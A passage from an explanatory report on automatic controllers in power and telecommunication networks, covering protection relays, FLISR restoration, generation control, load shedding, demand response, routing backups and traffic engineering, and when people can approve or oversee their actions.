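# Power and telecommunication networks that reconfigure themselves: how automatic responses contain or spread outages, and how they are overseen

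## What these networks do automatically, and why they do not wait for a person

Power and telecommunication networks contain many automatic controllers, which are devices or programs that change the network without a person's approval. When a branch touches a power line, a relay disconnects the line. When a digger cuts a cable, a router sends the traffic another way. Most controllers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. They usually keep a small fault small, but they can also spread it. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from an inquiry set up by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission companies, puts the first major disconnection at 12:32:57 and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21, 24 seconds later.

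### The power grid

Generators produce electricity, high-voltage transmission lines move it in bulk, and distribution lines take it to individual customers. The *Reliability Primer* (2024) from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) explains that transmitting at high voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. The heat lost in a line equals its resistance times the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Transformers raise the 10,000 to 25,000 volts that generators produce to as much as 765,000 volts for transmission, then lower it in stages to the 120 and 240 volts used in American homes.

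Transmission lines tie whole regions together. North America has four such interconnections, and FERC describes each of them as essentially one large machine.

Two facts about that machine explain most of its automation. Generators must produce power at the moment customers use it, because companies can store little electricity economically, although batteries are changing this. Nobody can steer alternating current down a chosen line the way an exchange routes a phone call, because the current takes every available path at once. It divides among those paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout. When a line drops out, its power moves immediately to the neighbouring lines, whether or not they have the capacity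 to carry it. Control-room staff can only change what generators produce, what customers draw or which lines are in service.

Frequency shows whether production and demand match. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Large deviations from the normal frequency make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades. The heavy spinning parts of turbines and generators resist changes in speed, and this inertia slows the change in frequency until governors respond. A governor measures a generator's shaft speed and lets in more or less steam to correct it. In FERC's example, a large generator in Kentucky suddenly fails, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators throughout the eastern interconnection each add a little power to make up the loss.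 Governors begin to respond within a fraction of a second, before staff can do anything. If the frequency still falls too far, relays begin load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid.

Frequency is common to the whole interconnection, but voltage varies from place to place. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Motors, air conditioners and power lines need it to maintain their electric and magnetic fields. If an area has too little, its voltage sags and in extreme cases collapses. If it has too much, which can happen when demand is light, the voltage can rise beyond what the insulation can withstand. Reactive power does not travel far, so equipment near the problem has to supply or absorb it. Automatic regulators on most generators continuously adjust how much the generators supply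 or absorb. Operators, the companies that run the networks, also connect capacitor banks to supply reactive power and reactors to absorb it.

Protection relays protect equipment from damage. A relay reads current, voltage or frequency from instruments on the line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the reading leaves a set range. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, so the relay often closes the breaker again after a preset delay. If the fault is still there, the relay reopens the breaker and the line stays out until a crew repairs it. Backup relays have longer delays, so they act only if the first relay fails to clear the fault, and they may cut off a larger part of the network.

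Any line or generator may therefore disconnect without notice, and operators plan for it. Their basic rule, called N-1 security, is that the grid must survive the loss of any single element without overloading or destabilising what remains. After a loss, operators must bring the grid back within normal limits, and into a state that could survive a further loss, as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. According to FERC, most areas can withstand two or more losses at once. But N-1 security alone does not guarantee that the grid will survive a second failure ten seconds after the first.

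### The telecommunication network

A mobile phone exchanges signals with a radio site (a mast and its electronics). Transport links, often optical fibre, connect radio sites to the core, the central systems that identify the subscriber, set up the connection and pass traffic to the internet or another operator. *Autonomous Networks for Service Providers* (2025), a white paper from the equipment maker Cisco, treats radio access, transport and core as separate domains, each of which can have its own automation.

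All of them depend on a control plane, the part of the network that directs traffic and determines which devices may connect. Other parts carry the traffic. If the control plane fails, customers can lose service even when every cable and mast is intact, because the network cannot admit their phones or route their data.

In a common design for telecommunication networks, each router, a machine that forwards data, keeps a map of the network and calculates the shortest path to every destination. When a link fails, the neighbouring routers notify the others, and all of them recalculate their paths. Because some routers finish before others, one may briefly send a packet to another that still uses the old map and sends it straight back, a fault that engineers call a micro-loop.

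Recalculating routes also leaves a gap in service, so routers keep a backup path ready. *Topology Independent Fast Reroute Using Segment Routing* (Bashandy, Litkowski and colleagues, 2025), an internet standard, specifies a method in which each router works out and installs its backup paths before anything breaks. A router that loses a direct link then switches to the backup without exchanging messages with any other router, and stays on it until it has finished its own recalculation. Like N-1 security, the method protects against a single failure, whether of a link, a router or a group of links that share a known weak point, such as a circuit board.

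Unlike electricity, data can also be delayed. A router can queue a packet or discard it, and the sender can transmit it again, though every repeat adds to the load.

### The closed loop, and three ways to decide

Governors and routers both measure the network, decide whether to respond, act, and measure again. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop when no person comes between the steps. A governor measures shaft speed, compares it with the target, lets in more steam if the shaft is slow, and measures the speed again. Similarly, a relay that recloses a breaker opens it, waits, closes it, and checks whether the fault has gone.

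Measuring again after it acts lets a controller correct an error without information about its cause. This can also cause problems, because the new reading combines the effect of the controller's own action with the effects of every other controller that responded to the same event, and a simple device cannot separate them.

A fixed-rule controller takes a set action when a measurement crosses a threshold. Most protection relays and load-shedding schemes work this way. Engineers choose the thresholds in advance from studies of typical conditions and past emergencies, so the response is fast and predictable. IECSA's *Wide Area Control System for the Self-healing Grid (SHG)*, a 2004 design document from an American project on future grid control, raises the objection that real emergencies often occur under conditions quite different from the ones engineers studied.

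Other controllers use a model of the network to choose the best settings. The program takes in live measurements, simulates the loss of a line or generator, and searches for settings that keep everything within limits at low cost. Grid engineers call the standard calculation optimal power flow. A router that computes shortest paths on its map solves a simpler problem of the same type. The program may give the result to staff as advice or carry it out itself in a closed loop, and IECSA provides for both. Its design also combines the model with fixed rules. The central program simulates possible emergencies and arms local devices with suitable settings in advance. It can also block a controller whose failure would do much more harm than its absence. All of this depends on an accurate model and complete data, and IECSA lists missing data among the difficulties.

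A learned controller makes decisions using a trained model instead of rules written by engineers. Cisco's examples include alarm thresholds that shift with traffic patterns, and AI agents, built on large language models, that receive a goal and plan the steps towards it. The company argues that engineers have written rules mainly for frequent events, while the next outage may start with a rare one. This criticism is fair, but a trained model also has few examples of rare events to learn from, and nobody can check its decisions by reading a list of settings. Although Cisco has an interest in selling such systems, in March 2025 it placed most service providers at level 2 of an industry autonomy scale that runs to 5. At level 2, people still do much of the oversight.

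### How long the network can wait

Some deadlines are too short for a person to meet. *Fast Reroute Extensions to RSVP-TE for LSP Tunnels* (Pan, 2005), an earlier internet standard, requires routers to move voice calls and similar traffic to a backup path within tens of milliseconds. IECSA allows 0.1 to 1.3 seconds for emergency load shedding or an emergency cut in generation.

| Action | Time | Could a person approve it first? | Source |
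|---|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a faulted line | Staff count such events in cycles, each 1/60 of a second | No | FERC |
| Governors respond to a fall in frequency | A fraction of a second | No | FERC |
| A router moves traffic to a prepared backup path | Tens of milliseconds | No | Pan |
| Emergency load shedding | 0.1 to 1.3 seconds | No | IECSA |
| Routers recalculate their paths | Longer than the switch to the backup path, and different for each router | In principle, while the backup path holds | Bashandy and colleagues |
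| Switches re-supply customers around a faulted distribution line | Begins after the relay has tried to reclose and failed; the duration depends on the scheme | Yes, at the price of a longer outage | FERC, for the reclosing |
| Control-room staff bring the grid back within its limits | At most 30 minutes | People make this decision themselves | FERC |

Human approval is physically impossible for the first four actions because a person needs several seconds just to read and understand an alarm. People can govern these actions only beforehand, when they choose the settings and decide which schemes to arm. In IECSA, staff take part in decisions that leave them enough time for "an educated action", and automation they have set up in advance handles the rest.

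Operators can choose whether a person must approve the slower actions. Staff who check a switching plan before it restores power to a street may notice that a repair crew is working on the line, but the street stays without power while they check. Manual control can also be too slow. Spain's operator manually switched its shunt reactors, which lower voltage, and on 28 April 2025 the voltage rose faster than staff could connect the remaining ones.

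The time available to disconnect a piece of equipment depends on the physical threat. A short circuit on a transmission line requires a response within a few cycles of the alternating current. An overload on the same line heats the wire, making it stretch and sag towards the trees below, but this can happen slowly enough that the line has an emergency rating of two or four hours. Requiring a person to approve every disconnection of that line would therefore be unworkable for short circuits but quite reasonable for overloads.

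### Cascades

A cascade is a chain in which one failure or automatic response triggers the next, so that the outage grows. Definitions differ on how far the chain must run. An IEEE working group's definition, quoted in PS-Wiki's *Cascading Outage* (2025), includes chains that halt before any customer loses supply. The stricter definition from Alberta's grid operator, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, covers only uncontrolled losses that cause widespread interruptions and spread beyond an area that studies had set in advance. The broader definition is more useful for understanding what stops a cascade, because the stricter one excludes cascades that were contained.

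A cascade can also spread from one infrastructure to another, as when a power cut shuts down radio sites. It can occur entirely in software, as in the October 2025 disruption at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services.

Judging automation in an outage involves four separate questions: whether it acted, whether the action was right locally, whether it was right for the whole network, and whether anyone could have stopped it. The answers can differ, as in the November 1965 blackout described in FERC's short history of North American blackouts. A relay with incorrect settings disconnected an overloaded line near Ontario, which was wrong even locally. Other heavily loaded lines failed, and several generators then shut down as designed because they could no longer send their power anywhere. Shutting down was right for the generators, but it left the network with less supply in the middle of a crisis,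 and the power swings that followed blacked out much of the Northeast.

Two days in July 1996 illustrate when people can and cannot step in. On 2 July, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and disconnected. A relay on a parallel line detected the same fault and wrongly disconnected that line too, before anyone could have overruled it. On 3 July, after a similar first fault under similar conditions, the voltage around Boise began to collapse, but control-room staff had time to act. They disconnected customers to preserve the rest of the system.

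## How a power grid restores and rebalances itself

When a fault trips a distribution line, every customer beyond the open breaker loses supply, even if the damage covers only a few metres of wire. Most of them could have power again once somebody isolated the damaged stretch and supplied the rest from another direction. In the traditional manual procedure, described by Villarreal Sardina (2015) in *Fault location, isolation and network restoration as a self-healing function*, customers phoned to report the outage, the control centre sent a crew, and the crew found the fault and then worked the switches, which could take several hours. According to a guide in the trade magazine T&D World, finding the fault manually takes roughly 20 to 30% of an outage, perhaps 45 to 60 minutes.

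### FLISR step by step

Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) automates most of this work. It depends on a layout in which each distribution line, or feeder, normally takes its power from one substation, and an open tie switch separates it from a neighbouring feeder. Closing the switch lets the neighbour supply part of the first feeder. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) sets out the basic sequence. Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021), part of the documentation for its grid control software, describes the checks between the steps.

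1. A relay opens the feeder's breaker. If the breaker recloses successfully, the software records a momentary outage and does nothing more. If it stays open, restoration begins.
2. The software locates the fault. Sensors along the feeder register the very high current that flows into a fault, so the damage lies between the last sensor that registered it and the next one along.
3. Switches on both sides of the damaged stretch open and isolate it. Customers between the substation and the damage can then get power back from their usual source.
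4. For the healthy sections beyond the damage, the software searches for tie switches that lead to another live feeder.
5. The software checks capacity. It estimates how much the cut-off section will draw, adds this to the neighbour's load, and calculates whether any line would exceed its limit. Oracle's product bases the estimate on measurements from just before the trip.
6. The software sends the switching commands and waits for each device to confirm. If a switch does not respond in time, the software marks the plan as timed out.

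Oracle's product also looks for conditions that should block the whole process, such as a safety tag on a switch or a crew's truck on the line. This replaces part of the check a person would otherwise make, provided someone has recorded where the crew is.

### Scripted, distributed and model-based versions

Operators can assign the decision to devices along the feeder, a central computer, or both. Apostolov compares these options in *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*.

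The simplest version follows a fixed sequence and needs no communication. It uses reclosers, breakers that can close again by themselves. If a fault occurs in the middle of a feeder, the recloser nearest the substation trips, tries to reclose, fails and locks open, and the rest of the feeder loses power. At the far end, the tie recloser detects the loss of voltage, waits perhaps 30 to 60 seconds so that the first recloser can finish its attempts, and closes. Power then flows from the neighbouring feeder into the fault. A recloser between the fault and the tie detects the surge of current and trips, usually within half a second. The damaged stretch is then isolated on both sides, and customers beyond it have power again. The method works even when a storm has knocked out every radio link, but it briefly re-energises the fault, and no device checks whether the neighbouring feeder can carry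 the extra load.

In a distributed version, the devices send messages directly to one another. Each compares its reading with those of its neighbours, so they can isolate the fault before the tie switch closes. According to Apostolov, modern installations restore power in under 200 milliseconds. If the messages stop, the devices can fall back on the local script.

The model-based version collects measurements at a control centre, where a program simulates the power flows under each possible plan. It can find the best plan for a complicated network, but it takes longer and stops working if the central computer or its links fail. Storms damage power lines and congest communication links, so the links may perform worst when the program has the most faults to handle. Hybrid schemes let local devices act alone when they lose contact with the centre. In an Irish trial that Apostolov cites, local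 devices executed their logic in about 2 milliseconds, while central control over a mobile network took 200 to 1,000 milliseconds or more.

| Version | Basis for the decision | Typical time to restore supply | Check on the neighbour's spare capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Timers and local voltage readings | Under a minute | None | Briefly re-energises the fault |
| Distributed | Messages between devices | Under a second | Limited to nearby readings | Needs fast and secure links |
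| Model-based | Simulation of the whole network | 10 to 60 seconds or more | Full, if the load estimates are right | Depends on one central system |

Any version that produces a plan before acting can also wait for approval. The Massachusetts utility NSTAR used three modes, according to the Department of Energy's 2014 report: control-room staff worked out the switching themselves, a computer proposed a sequence and staff confirmed it, or the computer carried out the sequence without confirmation. NSTAR tested all 166 of its schemes in the confirmation mode and moved them to full automation in 2013.

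In manual mode, Oracle's product leaves every plan for staff to review. In automatic mode, it carries out a plan if its capacity check predicts no overload, and otherwise leaves the plan for staff. This seems sensible because it lets staff focus on the doubtful cases. But if the load estimate is too low, the check can miss an overload, and a dangerous plan then goes ahead without review.

### Measured results

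The most detailed public figures are now more than ten years old. The Department of Energy studied 266 FLISR operations at five US utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. The itemised results add up to about 254,000 interrupted customers, against an estimated 462,000 without the technology, a reduction of 45%. Total interruption time fell by 51%. (The summary at the front of the report gives larger absolute savings, of 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes, than these itemised results support.)

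Fully automatic operations cut the number of interrupted customers by 55%, while operations that staff had to validate cut it by 35%. Much of this gap comes from how the industry counts interruptions, which enter the statistics only if they last five minutes or more. Automatic schemes usually finish in under a minute, while validated ones can take five minutes or longer, so a short delay for approval can cause a customer to be counted as interrupted. Interruption time is the fairer measure, and it fell by 53% with automatic operations and 47% with validated ones. This comparison also mixes different companies and feeders, since only CenterPoint Energy in Texas required validation throughout.

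Recent figures come mostly from the companies. Duke Energy (2026) reports that its system covers 82% of its Florida customers and has avoided more than 280,000 extended outages and 300,000 hours without power. Rogerson (2026) reports in *Self-healing technology keeps lights on in Florida* that these outages were all avoided in 2025, when no hurricane hit the state directly. T&D World's *Duke Energy's Self-Healing Technology Avoided More Than 950,000 Extended Power Outages* covers the period from January 2024, including that year's hurricanes, and gives a total of nearly 6.3 million hours saved. The average avoided outage would therefore have lasted about an hour in 2025 but more than six hours over the longer period, as restoration switching saves the most time when repairs take longest.

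Coverage elsewhere is uneven. National Grid had about 152,000 New York customers on 350 schemes in March 2025, according to T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026). That was about 9% of its customers in the state, up from 6.4% a year earlier, and the company aims for 60%. The same article reports that the Californian utility PG&E spent $194 million to equip about 30% of its circuits and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outage. The estimated benefit of $828.8 million values each minute at about $2.12, so the return depends on whether that value is reasonable. Alabama Power says its system restores supply in under two minutes "if FISR can find a solution", but average figures tend not to show this condition.

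All these savings are calculated by comparing a real outage with an estimate of what would have happened without the switching. Brian Deaver of EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, told T&D World that no standardised performance tests exist for FLISR. The switching almost certainly helps, but the figures are a poor basis for ranking different companies' systems.

### When the transfer overloads the neighbour

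The savings also don't account for a risk in the capacity check. Suppose a fault cuts off a healthy section that was drawing 4 megawatts (MW). A neighbouring feeder carries 5 MW and has a limit of 10 MW. The software adds the two loads, gets 9 MW, and closes the tie switch. But demand in the restored section comes back at 1.5 times its earlier level, or 6 MW. The neighbour now carries 11 MW and its relay trips, so the customers drawing its original 5 MW lose power along with the section that had just been restored.

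Demand can rise like this for two reasons. First, equipment restarts together. Say the section contains 1,000 air conditioners that each draw 2 kilowatts when running. On an ordinary afternoon their thermostats switch them on and off at different times, so only half run at any moment and together they draw 1 MW. During an outage the rooms warm up, so when power returns all the air conditioners run at once and draw 2 MW, which adds 1 MW to the demand the software estimated. Engineers call this cold load pickup. Second, electric motors draw several times their normal current for a few seconds while they start.

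The other cause is rooftop solar. Suppose the section's customers were using 5 MW before the outage and their rooftop panels supplied 1 MW of it, so the meter on the feeder registered only 4 MW. The panels disconnect during the outage and do not come back immediately, so the neighbour has to supply the full 5 MW. The missing solar power and the air conditioners together raise the load from 4 to 6 MW, which takes the neighbour over its limit of 10 MW. Either one alone would have brought it exactly to that limit.

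A longer outage increases the thermostat surge but not the solar gap. Few rooms have warmed after 30 seconds, so the surge is small if an automatic transfer restores power that quickly, but it may reach its full size if the transfer waits an hour for approval. The solar gap appears within seconds. IEEE 1547, the US standard for connecting small generators, has them wait 300 seconds by default after power returns and then take another 300 seconds to reach full output, so solar power may not be fully back until ten minutes after FLISR finishes.

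In *Considerations for Automatic Outage Restoration in Distribution Systems With Distributed Energy Resources*, Hauber, Wachter and colleagues (2025) tested the solar half of the problem in simulation. They connected a restoration program to a model network with 153 small generators and repeated the same fault under different settings. In some runs the program planned from the demand the feeder's instruments measured before the fault, and in others from customers' actual consumption.

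With the default reconnection times, the plan based on measured demand moved the whole section to one neighbour. This loaded a line there to 105% of its capacity and lowered the minimum voltage on the network to 85% of normal. The plan based on consumption kept the highest line loading to 79% and the lowest voltage at 91%, but only by leaving part of the healthy section without power. A line also reached 105% in a run with no small generators, so hidden generation is not the only possible cause of an overload, and the difference between the two plans is a better measure of its effect. The drop to 85% also delayed recovery, because generators may reconnect only above 88% of normal voltage. Those in the weakest spots had to wait for others to raise the voltage, so full output took about 21 minutes to return instead of ten.

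Human approval might not have prevented the overload, because a person checking the invented transfer would see the same 9 MW and the same 10 MW limit, and would probably approve it. Hauber and colleagues warn that staff who restore supply by hand can make the same mistake if they lack data on local generation. They prefer to solve this by metering at least the larger generators separately, which means paying for meters and communication links.

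A safety margin is cheaper. If *k* is the ratio of returning demand to earlier demand, the transfer in the example is safe only when

5 + 4*k* ≤ 10,

which means *k* can be at most 1.25. A program that assumed a value of 1.5 would have rejected the full transfer and looked for a smaller one. It could have restored customers who had been drawing up to 3.3 MW and left the rest until demand settled or the solar panels reconnected.

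### Balancing the transmission grid

FLISR moves customers from one power source to another. On the transmission grid, automatic controllers more often change how much power generators produce or customers draw. Governors halt a fall in frequency, but they don't restore it to exactly 60 hertz, and they leave more power flowing between regions than scheduled.

Automatic generation control corrects both errors. Every few seconds, a computer in each control area measures the frequency and the flows across the area's borders, then sends new output targets to selected generators. Its main difficulty is to tell a shortage in its own area from one elsewhere, because the frequency falls everywhere. Engineers solve this with a quantity called the area control error. In simplified form,

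area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

The bias is the number of megawatts that an area's governors add for each hertz that the frequency falls. Suppose two areas in a larger interconnection each have a bias of 2,000 MW per hertz. Area A loses a 140 MW generator, and the frequency settles at 59.98 hertz, 0.02 hertz below normal. Governors in each area respond by adding 40 MW. Area A's exports therefore fall by 100 MW, and its control error is −100 − 40 = −140 MW, which equals the output it lost. Area B exports 40 MW more than planned, and its error is 40 − 40 = 0. Area A then raises its generation by 140 MW, while Area B keeps its generation targets unchanged. Without the frequency term, Area B's computer would treat its extra exports as an error and cut generation during the shortage.

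If the frequency falls too fast for generators to catch up, relays disconnect customers in stages. For example, they might disconnect 6% of demand at 59.5 hertz, another 6% at 59.3 and another 6% at 59.1. The relays are spread across many substations and need no messages from a control centre, because each can measure the grid's frequency. They disconnect customers in stages because they cannot measure how much generation the grid has lost. If the first stage stops the fall in frequency, the later relays do not act. Disconnecting all three blocks at once could leave too much generation, drive the frequency up and cause generators to disconnect.

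Rooftop solar complicates load shedding too. Disconnecting the section in the feeder example removes 5 MW of consumption but also 1 MW of solar output, so the shortage shrinks by only 4 MW. If the panels were producing 6 MW on a bright day, disconnecting the section would make the shortage 1 MW worse.

Low voltage or an instruction from staff can also trigger load shedding. The North American emergency standard, quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), requires operating plans to provide for load shedding and lists the manual, voltage-based and frequency-based forms. Staff generally control reconnection, because reconnecting customers too early, or a surge in demand as they return, can lower the frequency again.

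A remedial action scheme responds to a specific event that engineers studied in advance, whereas governors and load-shedding relays respond to a measurement, whatever caused it. For example, a power station might produce 1,500 MW and send it out over two lines that can each carry 1,000 MW. Without a scheme, N-1 security would require the operator to hold the station to 1,000 MW at all times, because if one line failed, the other would have to carry the full output. With a scheme, the station can run at 1,500 MW, because the scheme automatically trips 500 MW of generation within a fraction of a second if either line is lost. Staff or a central computer arm the scheme when the station's output exceeds 1,000 MW and disarm it when it is no longer needed.

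The operator gets more use out of the existing lines, but the grid now depends on the scheme. The remaining line overloads if the scheme fails to act, and the grid loses 500 MW unnecessarily if it acts by mistake. Even a correct action creates a shortage that governors and automatic generation control must make up, so engineers have to study the scheme together with the other controllers, and regulators require a review before it goes into service. All of these controllers follow fixed rules, although researchers are training others to relieve overloads by switching lines.

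### Cutting demand at the peak

A grid can run short of power without any fault, for instance when a heatwave arrives while power stations are closed for maintenance. The operator then has more warning and can ask customers to use less before it has to disconnect anyone. In demand response, customers agree in advance to use less power when the grid needs it, usually in return for payment. A signal from the operator may raise thermostat settings, switch off water heaters or tell a factory to pause a process. Some equipment responds to the signal automatically, so nobody on site has to act. If thousands of air conditioners return to normal at once, they can create a new peak, like the surge in the feeder example, so operators do better to release them in groups.

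The North American standard ranks shortages by alert level. At the highest level, Energy Emergency Alert 3, the operator may have to cut off customers who have not agreed to interruptions. Before it requests that alert, the operator must bring all available generators online and activate the demand reductions its agreements allow.

In 2026 the US government also allowed PJM, which manages the transmission grid for more than 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, to make data centres run on their own backup generators during shortages. PJM asked for one of these orders on 17 May in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026). It forecast demand of about 135,000 MW during unusual May heat, while generators with a combined capacity of 40,400 MW were out of service, and expected reserves of less than 5,800 MW. It asked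 to use this power once it had exhausted almost every other tool, but before it cut off households.

PJM wanted the order to say expressly that local companies could disconnect data centres from the grid. Staff would decide when the shortage was bad enough, and equipment at each site would then switch automatically to backup power, so the data centre would keep running without drawing on the grid. The order that the U.S. Department of Energy issued the next day lets PJM direct backup generation to run and call on local companies to help, but its operative paragraphs do not mention disconnection. They exempt generators that serve critical needs, including those at hospitals, emergency call centres and water treatment plants.

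The U.S. Department of Energy had granted a similar power in winter, through an order that ran from 26 to 31 January, according to its notice about PJM, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). For another order, which took effect on 30 June, PJM defined large loads as sites with a peak of at least 50 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended the power to 7 July and reported that conditions on the evening of 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the backup generators. The department granted the power again on 14 July and 1 September.

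Each of these orders lasts for days and depends on a declared emergency, but PJM also sought standing rules. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a plan under which new data centres of 50 MW or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM next proposed a single one-year review of requests to connect both large loads and new generators (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

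## How a communication network reroutes traffic and absorbs peaks

A communication network can steer, delay or refuse traffic, so its operator has more ways to handle failures and peaks than a grid operator has. But rerouted traffic still needs spare capacity, and many automatic controllers move traffic without checking whether the new path has any.

### Shortest paths and link costs

In link-state routing, each router uses a shared map of the network to find the shortest path, which is the one with the lowest total cost. Engineers assign a cost to each link in advance. *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) specifies a widely used version, in which each router sends its neighbours a list of its working links and their costs, and the neighbours pass it on until every router has it. If two paths tie, a router divides the traffic equally between them.

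Suppose router A sends 60 gigabits per second (Gbps) to router D and can reach it through B, C or E. Every link can carry 100 Gbps except the one from E to D, which can carry only 10. Engineers have given that link a routing metric of 20 to keep traffic off it.

| Path | Link costs | Total cost | Total if someone enters 2 instead of 20 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–D | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 Gbps |
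| A–C–D | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 100 Gbps |
| A–E–D | 1 + 20 | 21 | 3 | 10 Gbps |

Router A normally sends its traffic to router D through router B. If the link from B to D fails, the traffic moves to the remaining path with the lowest routing metric, which runs through router C. This adds 60 Gbps to the 30 Gbps that C already sends to D, so the link from C to D now carries 90 Gbps, which is within its limit.

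Suppose an engineer enters 2 instead of 20 as the cost of the link from E to D. A's traffic still goes through B, because that path has the lowest cost. But when the link from B to D fails, the path through E has a cost of 3, which is lower than that of the path through C. The routers then send all 60 Gbps toward a link that can carry 10, while the link from C to D has 70 Gbps to spare. They don't correct this, because the cost is fixed and doesn't depend on load. The mistake is also easy to miss beforehand, since A's traffic doesn't use the link until another one fails.

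A link can overload even when the costs are correct. If C's own traffic grows to 50 Gbps, the same failure puts 110 Gbps on the link from C to D, 10 Gbps more than it can carry. The excess is delayed or lost, although the path through E could carry exactly that amount. Shortest-path routing leaves the path through E idle because it sends all of A's traffic along the lowest-cost path.

### Backup paths

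In the same example, a micro-loop can form while the routers recalculate. B is the first to detect that its link to D has failed, so it sends packets along its best remaining route, which goes back through A. A returns them to B until it has recalculated its own routes.

The backup paths that Bashandy and colleagues specify avoid this by attaching instructions to each packet. B has worked out in advance that a packet for D should go to A and then take the link to C. A follows these instructions instead of looking up its own route to D, and C's route to D is the same on the old map and the new one. Most backup paths need fewer instructions. In measurements on nine real networks, one instruction or none was enough for at least 98% of destinations when one link failed.

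The loop still forms if B finishes recalculating before A does, because B then abandons the backup path and stops attaching the instructions. One remedy is for B to wait a little longer before switching to its new route.

A router does not measure the load on a backup path before using it. Bashandy and colleagues therefore favour a backup that follows the path the routers are expected to choose after recalculating, because many operators already size their links for that traffic. Earlier methods could pick a poor detour, such as sending traffic from a large core link through an edge router with only small links. The recommended path can still become congested if the operator has left too little spare capacity.

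The prepared path also depends on what engineers expect to fail. If they have configured a router for the loss of an entire neighbouring router, it sends traffic around that neighbour even when only one link has broken. This detour works, but it may be longer than necessary.

### Moving traffic according to load

In the 110 Gbps example, a central program can do better than shortest-path routing by sending 50 Gbps of A's traffic through C and 10 Gbps through E, which fills both links to D exactly and loses nothing. Engineers call this traffic engineering. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud companies use it on the networks between their data centres. Every 5 to 10 minutes, the program collects the capacity of every link and the demand between every pair of sites, calculates the best division of traffic,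 and sends new instructions to hundreds of routers. Operators choose what counts as best, for example the most traffic delivered or the lowest load on the busiest link. If demand exceeds capacity everywhere, the program can only select which traffic to hold back.

The cycle is too slow to respond to a sudden failure, so routers need their local backup paths in the meantime. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each router solve part of the calculation as soon as it detects a change. The proposed system found near-optimal solutions within seconds in tests on an emulated network of 750 nodes, not a live network.

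*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports on every major outage in one large cloud network between 2019 and 2024. The most common root cause was incorrect input to the central controller, which caused more than a third of the outages. The figure comes from a single operator, although engineers at other cloud companies told the researchers that they had the same problem.

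In one of these outages, a software update introduced a bug into the programs that collected data from the routers. The programs stopped waiting for every router to reply, so the map they passed on lacked about a third of the network's capacity. The controller calculated the best plan for that smaller network and held back traffic that the real network had room for. Automatic checks rejected maps that were empty or had an empty region, but this map passed because it showed some capacity in every region. In the five-router example, a map that showed 67 Gbps on the link from C to D instead of 100 would make the controller hold back 33 of the 110 Gbps, even though all of it would fit.

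Krentsel and colleagues' system compares the controller's inputs with the routers' byte counts. If a site sends 50 Gbps along a path, every counter on that path should register it, so a wrong demand figure produces mismatches in many places, while a faulty counter produces only a few. During a four-week trial on the live network, the system raised no false alarms and caught the one known case of bad input. A single case is weak evidence of how reliably it would catch others, and most of the support for its accuracy comes from simulation.

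A fault in a single central controller can disrupt the whole network. Some cloud companies have therefore divided their networks into slices with independent controllers, so that each fault stays within one slice. But these controllers can make conflicting plans. In an example from Devraj and colleagues, two controllers plan how to split the same 150 Gbps of traffic between two routes. The controller for the sending end puts 100 Gbps on the first route and 50 on the second, while the controller further along plans for the reverse. The first route then delivers 100 Gbps to a link where the second controller has set aside only 50.

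These disagreements arise without any software bug, because each controller estimates demand from its own imperfect measurements. In the network that Devraj and colleagues studied, the estimates differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all site pairs, and the resulting congestion could push links 30% over their capacity. When two routes are equally good, every way of dividing traffic between them gets the same score, so a tiny difference in the estimates can produce a completely different plan. Devraj and colleagues add a penalty based on the square of the traffic on each route. For two equal routes, the penalty is smallest when the traffic divides evenly, so estimates of 150 and 152 Gbps lead to plans of 75 and 76 Gbps per route. In their evaluation, this cut the congestion from disagreements by a factor of 14, without the controllers exchanging messages.

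### Radio cells that cover for each other

Mobile operators also automate the radio sites at the edge of the network. Each site serves one or more cells, the areas where phones connect to it. *Self-Healing in Emerging Cellular Networks* (Asghar et al.) estimates that operators can spend up to 1.7% of their revenue on fixing problems caused by outages, and argues that detecting and compensating for outages by hand slows recovery. *TS 28.313* (2024), a specification from the mobile standards body 3GPP, describes a closed loop for adjusting the cells but leaves the decision method to the manufacturer.

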